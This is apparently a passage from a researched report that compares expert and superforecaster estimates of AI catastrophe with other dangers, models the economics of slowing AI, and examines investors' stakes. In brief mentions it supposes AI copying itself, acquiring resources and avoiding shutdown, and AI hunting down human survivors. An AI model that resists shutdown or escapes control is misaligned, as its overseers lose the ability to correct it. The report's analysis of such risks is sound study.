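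Such a contest might not settle anything about extinction for a long time. The 22 participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow their 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

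## How AI ranks against other dangers in numbers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The statement puts AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't rank the three or give a probability for any of them, so someone who thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as extinction from AI could still have signed it.

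In 2023, Khosla ranked killer AI as a lesser danger than biological warfare and a far lesser one than China. The best way to check a ranking like this is to have the same people estimate several dangers using the same definitions, but few studies have done so.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks.

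Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams to compare forecasts and argue. Each team wrote up its best arguments for high and low answers, and participants could revise their own forecasts until the end of October.

The organisers could not easily reward accurate forecasts of whether humanity will survive until 2100, because they would have to wait 78 years and could not pay anyone if humanity died out. So for dates after 2030 they also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and rewarded those who came closest. They gave prizes for well-argued explanations too.

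The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

In each row, "specialists" means experts on that danger. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that about 30 specialists answered on AI and 13 on nuclear weapons, but only seven on pathogens. The organisers feared that participants might give someone dangerous ideas, so they kept the pathogen questions out of the team discussions and put them in a separate survey afterwards.

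### Catastrophe and extinction give different rankings

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures implies that nearly one in five AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 50 nuclear ones. These ratios are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

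A nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants expected a war between great powers to hit the northern hemisphere hardest and to spare remote places such as Pacific islands. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI ranks higher as an extinction risk because it could hunt down survivors. Some forecasters doubted that it would, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. They argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little from using the resources needed to kill them.

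An investor who says that nuclear war is a bigger danger than AI agrees with the superforecasters about catastrophe but not about extinction. The specialists' figures are highest for AI in both cases, but selection effects make them less useful for ranking dangers, since nuclear specialists might have given AI a much lower figure than AI specialists did. The superforecasters assessed all three dangers, so their figures can be compared directly.

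The tournament's forecasts conflict with Khosla's ranking of biological warfare. The superforecasters put AI well above engineered pathogens for both outcomes, and the specialists also put AI higher. This doesn't quite refute him, because the tournament's AI questions didn't exclude misuse, while Khosla was talking only about "sentient AI". The tournament also couldn't test his main claim, which concerns Chinese leadership in technology. Its questions about catastrophe counted deaths, and Chinese leadership might do the world great harm without killing anyone.

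### How far to trust the forecasts

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without materially changing each other's views, although both groups had incentives to share their best arguments.

Both groups may also have been unrepresentative. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

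Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%. Hadshar thinks this might justify giving lower estimates more weight, but she also suggests that superforecasters may just know what their friends think, because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

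The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%, but their estimates for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to less than half of that. Medians needn't add up exactly, and other dangers may account for some of the difference, but a gap this large suggests that the small percentages are rough.

Nuclear weapons have a longer history than advanced AI, but that history rules out very little. Some forecasters used the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of years without an event to get the highest yearly chance still reasonably compatible with the record. At the time of the tournament, the world had gone 77 years since Hiroshima without a nuclear catastrophe, so the highest plausible chance was about 4% a year. At that rate, a catastrophe before 2100 would be about 95% likely. The superforecasters' estimate of 4% for the whole period therefore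 depends heavily on judgement, as their figure for AI does.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

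People who expect slow AI progress have less reason to expect a disaster this century. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Without that assumption, they had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%. Specialists' estimates rose from 2% to 6% with the assumption. Part of each rise may come from the wording, since the later question didn't require AI to be the cause.

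But the specialists' better record on AI doesn't show that they are right about extinction, since someone can misjudge how soon a machine will win at mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Over all the questions that could be checked, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who did well on these short-term questions were just as worried about the long term as those who did badly.

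The superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they expected AI to reach 80% reliability by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030.

### The forecasts of spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, it asked them how likely an AI catastrophe was under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

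| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Combining these figures into one forecast requires an estimate of how likely rapid AI progress is. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, a 25% chance of rapid progress would put the risk by 2100 at 4% (a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 2%), while a 75% chance would put it at 8%.

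The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In the scenario where AI improves rapidly, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI, more than to all other dangers combined. In the scenario where it improves slowly, AI's share was about 30%.

That is awkward for Khosla, who expects AI to match every function of the human brain within ten years. His forecast is slower than the rapid scenario but much closer to it than to the slow one. Burry can more consistently say that other dangers are larger, because he doesn't think current models will lead to AGI. But the panel's experts are mostly judging other dangers from outside their own fields. A specialist in pandemics might accept their figure for AI and still think they had underestimated the danger of disease.

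Most of the panel expected AI to do serious damage on a much smaller scale. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, the sort of risks that Khosla and Kaplan want people to worry about.

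### How likely is a fatal asteroid?

The last asteroid known to have caused a mass extinction struck about 66 million years ago and wiped out most of the dinosaurs. One such impact in 66 million years is a chance of one in 660,000 per century, or about 0.00015%. The chance in the coming century is probably lower, because astronomers have found nearly all near-Earth asteroids of that size and none is on course to hit the Earth.

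In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a more cautious figure, a 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural causes over the next century, as Hadshar notes. This includes supervolcanoes and other natural disasters as well as asteroids, so it works as an upper limit on the risk from asteroids. The table divides three estimates of the risk from AI by each figure.

| Median estimate for AI | Compared with all natural causes (0.01%) | Compared with asteroids alone (0.00015%) |
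|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023, within 100 years: 5% | 500 times | 33,000 times |
| AI specialists in the tournament, by 2100: 3% | 300 times | 20,000 times |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, by 2100: 0.38% | 38 times | 2,500 times |

The factor depends on how big an asteroid has to be to kill everyone. If one that big hits every ten million years, the factor falls from 33,000 to 5,000, but no reasonable choice of size brings the two risks close together. Even the sceptics in the institute's 2023 study, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12%, thought it was hundreds of times as likely as an impact by an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

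The asteroid figure is based on much better evidence, from craters, fossils and telescopes, than the AI figures, which are people's judgements about something that has never happened. Khosla could be right if those judgements are thousands of times too high.

Some evidence suggests that errors that large are possible. In Karger's lightning experiment, estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower when people gave odds instead of percentages. A drop of that size would put the AI researchers' estimate below the asteroid risk. One of the institute's staff, replying to a reader in a personal capacity, thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only the public.

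If the percentage format inflated everyone's estimates of AI, nuclear war and pathogens equally, the figures would be too high but their order would stay the same. The institute found that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so some of the disagreement about AI may reflect different views of how dangerous the world is in general. Inflated estimates could still distort the comparison with asteroids, because the frequency of impacts doesn't depend on how a survey question is worded.

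### What business and government leaders expect

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) supports Khosla's priorities better than the forecasting studies do, at least in the short term. For this yearly report, the Forum asked more than 1,000 people in business, government, universities and other organisations how severe they expected 33 risks to be. Harmful effects of AI ranked 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten.

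The respondents ranked "geoeconomic confrontation" first over the next two years, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and other economic weapons by rival states. Misinformation came second. Khosla's worries are close to both, although the respondents may have had American tariffs in mind as much as China. Over the next ten years, they ranked extreme weather first.

AI's jump from 30th to fifth fits a common view among people who aren't AI researchers, that the technology will become dangerous but hasn't yet. The respondents answered before the Hugging Face attack, which might have raised the two-year ranking. Fifth place is not a forecast of extinction, because the Forum's category covers any harm to people, businesses or economies, and the Forum asked how severe respondents expected the harm to be but didn't ask for the chance of human extinction.

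### Dangers that overlap

All these rankings treat AI as separate from other dangers, but a disaster could belong to several categories. Suppose terrorists use an AI model to design a virus, and it kills a billion people. An engineered pathogen, AI and human malice would all have caused the disaster. A study that counted it only under pathogens would make AI look safer than one that counted it under AI.

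Participants in the tournament said AI might use nuclear or biological weapons to kill large numbers of people. Williams suggests that the biological specialists may also have allowed for an AI releasing a pathogen, which would help explain why their estimates of the overall danger were high compared with their forecasts of attacks by people.

The 2026 panel also disagreed about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. Some experts attributed most of it to AI because they could hardly imagine a future disaster in which AI played no part. Others thought nuclear war and disease were substantial dangers with or without AI. The two groups might give AI very different shares of the total even if they agreed on how likely each kind of disaster was.

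The overlap includes the dangers that most worry Khosla and Thiel, which are authoritarian power and a state that nobody can escape. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. By its standard, China and Russia already are. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, such as the United States, India or Germany, would join them. Experts who gave higher estimates argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. If they are right, a country that races ahead in AI to protect its democracy from China could become authoritarian itself.

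### The largest danger and the best use of money

Even a perfect ranking by probability wouldn't show where more money or researchers would help most, because some dangers are easier to reduce than others. Cutting a 4% risk by a fifth prevents more harm than cutting a 10% risk by a hundredth, if the two disasters are equally bad. In Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, for example, nuclear specialists estimated that the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would fall by 20% if nuclear-armed states systematically reviewed their safeguards against accidental launch. Superforecasters estimated a 10% reduction.

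The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would allocate an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, to reduce existential risk. Both superforecasters and experts assigned the largest share to AI, although the superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely to cause a catastrophe. The organisers also asked participants to imagine a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these dangers, and to divide $50 billion among them. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI.

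Hadshar suggests that the participants saw AI as underfunded compared with nuclear risk, even if it deserved less money overall. Extra money can do more where little has been spent, because the first few people to work on a neglected problem can take the easiest opportunities to reduce it. The participants answered in 2022, and AI safety has attracted more money and attention since, so the advantage of adding to it may have shrunk. But someone can consistently think that another danger is larger and that AI should get the extra money, so Khosla can rank China first and still want to "overfund" safety research.

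## Whether slowing AI would cost more than it saves

Khosla and many safety specialists agree on funding more safety research, which need not delay AI. A slowdown is harder to defend because it also postpones whatever good AI would do. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from cancer and heart disease. If AI would lead to cures, each year of delay means another year of deaths at the old rate. Poor countries would also stay poor for longer, and safer cars and earlier warning of pandemics would come later.

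People who die because a useful technology was held back are easy to overlook. If a regulator holds back a good drug, nobody knows which patients it would have saved, whereas newspapers can name the people killed by a harmful drug she approved. Andreessen's belief that developing AI is a moral obligation rests largely on such unseen losses. In a manifesto of October 2023, he called deaths that AI could have prevented if people had not held it back "a form of murder".

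The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate how much danger AI's benefits could justify. He was struck that people in the industry thought AI might matter more than electricity and be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. His first rough calculations surprised him, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

### How much risk riches are worth

Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. American officials typically value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. The average American consumes about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

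A one-step calculation, simpler than Jones's own models, turns this into a limit on risk. Suppose AI either kills everyone, with probability p, or immediately makes everyone 55 times richer. If V is the value of a year of life after that, in today's units, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − p) × V > 6

V depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people spend more. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. V is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of 55, or about 10, and a rational society would accept up to a 40% risk of extinction.

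But an extra dollar may be worth only a quarter as much to someone who spends twice as much, which economists call a relative risk aversion of 2. In that case, more money does little to make up for a risk of death once people are comfortable. V is then 7 − 1/55, or just under 7, and the limit falls to 14%. Even unlimited wealth would hardly raise the limit, because V can never go above 7.

### Jones's own figures

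Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses two more realistic models. The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024. In the first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries some risk of extinction each year, and society decides how long to run it. It should stop when

v = g ÷ δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

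With a yearly risk of 1%, society should keep running the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years, in which consumption rises 57% and the total risk reaches 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't run the AI. Jones says he made up both yearly risks, but they show how much the answer can depend on one percentage point.

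In his second model, all the danger comes at once, when people adopt the technology, so the model doesn't use a yearly risk. It calculates the highest risk worth accepting.

| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
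| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 4.9% is much lower than the 14% in the one-step calculation because Jones assumes that the economy would grow 2% a year without AI and that the extra wealth takes time to build up.

Under exactly logarithmic utility, any chance of survival, however small, would justify a gamble on unlimited wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, as most people would, and that is a good reason to give more weight to the lower rows, where growth alone justifies a risk of only a few per cent.

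### Why cures matter more than growth

In the last column, Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra money does, and it can directly offset a chance of dying early.

So the investors' argument is much stronger for medicine than for growth, but a lifespan of 200 years is a lot to assume. If AI lowered the death rate only from 1% to 0.9%, adding about 11 years to life expectancy, the limit under Jones's equation would be about 10%. That is the same as the median estimate of existential risk in AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers.

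More than half of those researchers gave 10% or more, so with a risk aversion of 2 they should think AI too dangerous to adopt for growth alone. If they expected AI to double their lifespan, about three-quarters of the researchers should accept the risk. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below every figure in the table, so they could support adopting AI even for growth alone. This comparison is rough, because the researchers' figures include permanent disempowerment and Jones considers only extinction.

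MIT Sloan reports that 272 experts surveyed in a study put the catastrophic risks of AI far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. But those thresholds apply to more ordinary activities, such as running a chemical plant, which don't offer benefits as large as the extra century of life that AI might bring.

### Now, later or never

Jones's second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, while most supporters of a slowdown want to adopt it later. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until research has made AI safer, and says his calculations apply once waiting can't reduce the risk any further. Someone who thinks the benefits of AI outweigh a 10% risk of extinction should still wait a year if that would cut the risk to 5%.

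By a rough count, a one-year delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths if AI would otherwise halve the number of deaths each year. The world has just over eight billion people, so lowering the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points would save slightly more lives than that on average. A ten-year delay would have to lower the chance by nearly four points to make up for the lives lost.

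This calculation treats every death alike, although most people who died during a delay would be old, and extinction would kill children too. Adding a one-year delay to Jones's second model, which accounts for how long people live, gives a similar result. Assuming that AI would halve the death rate, that risk aversion is 2 and that the initial risk of extinction is 10%, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about half a percentage point.

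That is a modest requirement if the risk is 10%, since safety researchers would only have to remove a twentieth of it in a year. But no delay can take 0.4 percentage points off a risk of 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate. By this calculation, a superforecaster with that estimate should oppose even a one-year delay if she is confident that AI would halve the number of deaths.

*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, an online post for effective altruists, adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. Its original results on the best length of pause contained a coding error that could make the program return an answer that wasn't the best one. The corrected results, from August 2025, showed that some pause was best in certain cases.

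Models like these can't show whether a real delay would make AI safer. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. But a pause could achieve nothing if companies spent it waiting, or if a less careful rival took the lead. It might also increase the danger, because chips would keep improving and developers could use them all at once when the pause ended.

The count may also overstate how many deaths a delay would cause. Medical researchers could keep using existing AI to look for drugs, and new drugs need years of trials anyway. If most cures would come from existing or specialised systems, delaying frontier AI by a year might cause far fewer than 30 million deaths.

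### People who are not yet born

Jones discounts the future in the main figures, so people living centuries from now count for little. If they counted as much as people alive today, extinction would be a far greater loss. With a risk aversion of 2, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%.

This result reverses if AI also halves the death rate. The acceptable risk then rises to 91%, because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. Jones shows that longer lives still raise the acceptable risk without this assumption. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespan, twice as many people will be alive at any time, and someone who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a 50% risk.

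Few people would accept a 50% chance of extinction so that their descendants could live to 200. Even those who would have little reason to hurry, since future generations could live that long whether AI arrived this decade or the next. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Nick Bostrom argued that the future could be so long and contain so many people that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

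A permanent ban is different because it could deprive future generations of nearly all the benefits of AI. Thiel fears that a slowdown would turn into something close to a permanent ban, and the history of nuclear power lends his fear some support.

### Who takes the gamble

Jones's models treat humanity as one decision-maker, but some people have more to gain than others. Under the one-step calculation with a risk aversion of 2, someone who spends half the American average should accept a 28% risk of extinction to become 55 times richer, while someone who spends ten times the average should accept only 1.4%. Jones likewise expects the rich to be less willing than the poor to take the risk.

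This implies that wealthy investors should be among the most cautious if they cared only about consumption, because they have little to gain from consuming more. Some may care more about living longer, or about what AI could do for poorer people. But the poor would get 55 times richer only if they shared in the gains, which Jones assumes in his models.

The people who would bear the risk mostly have no say in the decision, though Americans can at least vote. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad. When asked to choose, 73% said developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% said the reverse. The poll followed weeks of alarming news,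 and respondents weren't asked to weigh the danger against a cure for cancer.

### Paying for safety instead

A country could also reduce the risk by spending money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, again starts from the value of a life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of America's economic output per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of output a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, his full model supports spending at least 1% of output a year, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

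Jones's January 2025 draft compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them. Many experts think AI poses at least as great a danger over the next decade.

Spending on this scale could make a slowdown less necessary if it produced results quickly. But money can't always replace time, because researchers may have to build a model and study it before they know what is wrong with it. Gilson (2026) notes that the money would have to be diverted from the AI race, so heavy spending on safety might slow AI down anyway.

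### What researchers want

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. This appears to be the survey that the technology news site Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October, since the results match. Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers not yet peer-reviewed.

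According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of respondents wanted frontier development to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, about 55% in total. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The remaining fifth presumably included people who wanted to speed up and people with no opinion.

The 55% is weak evidence of a majority among AI researchers. With so few respondents, chance alone could shift the figure by about ten points either way. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives the response rate or the exact questions, so it is hard to tell whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. Cybernews also asked its questions a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when the subject was in the news.

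In the much larger AI Impacts survey of December 2024, only 34% said a slower pace would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have moved since then, particularly after the Hugging Face attack, but respondents were also asked what would make them optimistic, rather than what developers should do. In UCL's earlier survey, also from 2024, 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, but someone happy with the current pace could also disagree with that.

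The Cybernews results on risk are mixed:

- More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy.
- About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Only 8% said it was not at all plausible.
- Asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 38% chose misuse and 28% chose effects on society, such as concentrated power and economic disruption. AI systems with the wrong goals came third, with 20%.
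- Nearly half (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

At least a few respondents must both expect AI to do good and want to slow it down, because the two groups add up to more than 100%. Those views are consistent if they think a delay would remove some of the risk and keep most of the benefits. Some of those who want a slower pace must put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, so fear of catastrophe may not be their main reason.

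In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are*, 2026). Someone could oppose a slowdown today and still sign it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was blunter in September, writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

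A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, covered almost exactly what Jones's models calculate. The respondents were 111 national security specialists, who might be expected to share Khosla's concern about rivals. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had already reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing to keep America's lead. They answered before the summer's incidents. IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* names the Future of Life Institute as IST's partner in the project. That group had a stake in the answer, because it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

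### What the investors have to believe

If Andreessen is right that AI cannot turn on people, a slowdown would not reduce the risk of losing control of it, and each year of delay could lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. His conclusion depends almost entirely on how likely AI is to turn on people. If the risk were 10%, economic growth alone would justify going ahead only if the value of extra wealth fell slowly as people got richer. Otherwise, AI would also have to lengthen lives considerably. Even then, he would have to explain why a year's delay couldn't reduce the risk by half a percentage point.

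Khosla can accept a somewhat higher risk because he expects AI to provide free doctors and thinks a delay might let China win. He has to believe either that waiting would do little for safety or that Chinese dominance would be bad enough to outweigh the gain in safety. Thiel's case depends on how likely a temporary slowdown is to become a permanent tyranny, a possibility Jones's models leave out.

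Jones points out that AI is most likely to be dangerous if it is powerful enough to transform living standards. Investors who expect AI to double human lifespans but dismiss the danger are therefore assuming that researchers will learn to control such a system before anyone builds it. A slowdown would give researchers more time to do so.

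## Whether financial stakes explain the difference

A simpler explanation for the investors' confidence is that they make money from AI. People who own shares in AI companies could lose money if AI development slowed, so they have a reason to say a slowdown is unnecessary. If this explains their views, investors with similar stakes should mostly agree, and those who bet against AI companies should be more likely to see danger.

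### What the investors own

Khosla Ventures put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, before the company had anything to sell. Andreessen and Horowitz are among the largest investors in AI companies, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Their firm has backed OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and many smaller start-ups. Andreessen's fear that regulation will protect the biggest companies fits this portfolio, since small companies can least afford lawyers and safety tests.

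Thiel's financial interests are more mixed. He was an early investor in DeepMind, pledged money to OpenAI when it was a new non-profit, and co-founded Palantir. His venture firm, Founders Fund, later bought OpenAI shares. But his hedge fund sold all its Nvidia shares in the third quarter of 2025.

Burry, by contrast, bet against AI companies. A regulatory filing in November 2025 showed that his fund held put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on $187 million worth of Nvidia shares and $912 million worth of Palantir shares. He said the Palantir options had cost him only about $9.2 million, though many headlines reported the sums in the filing as the size of his bet. Palantir was co-founded by another investor who plays down the danger of AI.

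### What they spent on elections

Andreessen and Horowitz's political donations of $116 million would make financial sense only under fairly strong assumptions. If their firm's AI holdings are worth $20 billion and strict regulation would reduce that by a tenth, the loss would be $2 billion. Venture capitalists typically keep about a fifth of their funds' profits, so the partners would lose about $400 million. To pay for itself, the spending would have to lower the chance of such regulation by 29 percentage points. The real holdings may be larger, and not all the donations were about AI. But someone who believes, as Andreessen does, that holding AI back causes deaths would have a reason to give this much even with no money invested in AI.

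Each man gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future in 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reported that most of the candidates the group backed in competitive races lost in November. The worst defeat was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Estimates of what the group and a closely linked fund spent on her range from $4.1 million (NDTV Profit) to $4.8 million (Miller and colleagues).

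Leading the Future had more success in the primaries, where it spent $27.4 million, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Nearly 30% of that went on opposing Alex Bores, who lost even though Public First spent almost twice as much, $15 million, supporting him.

Helping a candidate also didn't guarantee his support. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed, NDTV Profit reported. The donors do have one advantage in the Senate, where a federal AI law needs 60 votes, so 41 senators can block it.

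People with large stakes in AI companies gave to both sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contributed $25 million to Leading the Future, then cancelled a second gift of the same size after his employees objected. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's super PAC had raised when Scripps News examined the filings. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, so a stake in a leading AI company doesn't determine which campaign someone will pay for, although Anthropic may hope that regulation will hurt its rivals more than itself.

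### A hedge fund manager who wants AI to slow down

Greg Jensen has as much financial reason as Khosla to want AI companies to thrive. He invested early in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he is one of three chief investment officers at Bridgewater Associates, which Fortune (2023) called the world's largest hedge fund.

On 11 September 2026, the day before Amodei published his essay, Jensen said on a Bloomberg podcast that the situation resembled February 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading and most governments had not yet acted. He expected governments to do nothing about AI until it started killing people, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA*. That week another hedge fund manager, Paul Tudor Jones, compared the arrival of AI to waiting for a category 6 hurricane, which is above the top of the official scale.

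Jensen reasoned that if people can create an intelligence that is smarter than they are and pursues its own goals, "the rest follows logically" (quoted in McIntyre, 2026, *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People*). It doesn't quite follow, because developers might still control such a system, or it might never gain power that nobody could take back.

He suggested slowing AI down by making companies legally responsible for crimes their systems commit. According to *KI schlägt Menschen beim Investieren?*, he replied to the objection that China would press ahead by saying that the Communist Party has its own interest in a stable society. This could answer Khosla, but a government worried about unrest might restrict its citizens' use of AI and still build the most powerful models for itself.

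In July, Jensen and Bridgewater's other investment chiefs had told clients that regulation could disrupt AI spending by making returns lower or less certain, according to CNA's *Government engagement with AI creates more uncertainty for investors, Bridgewater CIOs warn*. So Jensen was recommending something his own firm expected to be bad for AI investments. Burry could say that a slower race would protect the two leading companies Jensen had backed. But that explanation works less well for legal liability, because the Hugging Face attack would have made OpenAI one of the first to pay.

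Jensen still uses AI despite his warning. Bridgewater has increased its use of AI 200-fold, measured by the amount of text and data its models process, and he expects that within a few years AI will be much better at investing than all the firm's staff combined.

### Tallinn and Buffett

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has invested in AI companies while funding research into the danger they pose. He was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause, which would have applied to Anthropic too. He has said he invests partly to have some influence over the companies and to displace money from people who care less about safety.

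Critics can reply that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, and that Tallinn helped create another competitor in the race he wanted to slow. That is a reasonable objection to his strategy, but it doesn't suggest that he warns about AI to make money, since he was worried about AI long before Anthropic existed.

Warren Buffett, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway until the end of 2025, has less at stake. He avoided AI start-ups, and Berkshire's main exposure was through shares in large companies such as Apple. At its annual meeting in 2023, he compared AI to the atomic bomb, which people invented for good reasons but could not un-invent. A year later, he told shareholders about a fake video of himself that was so convincing he might have sent money in response.

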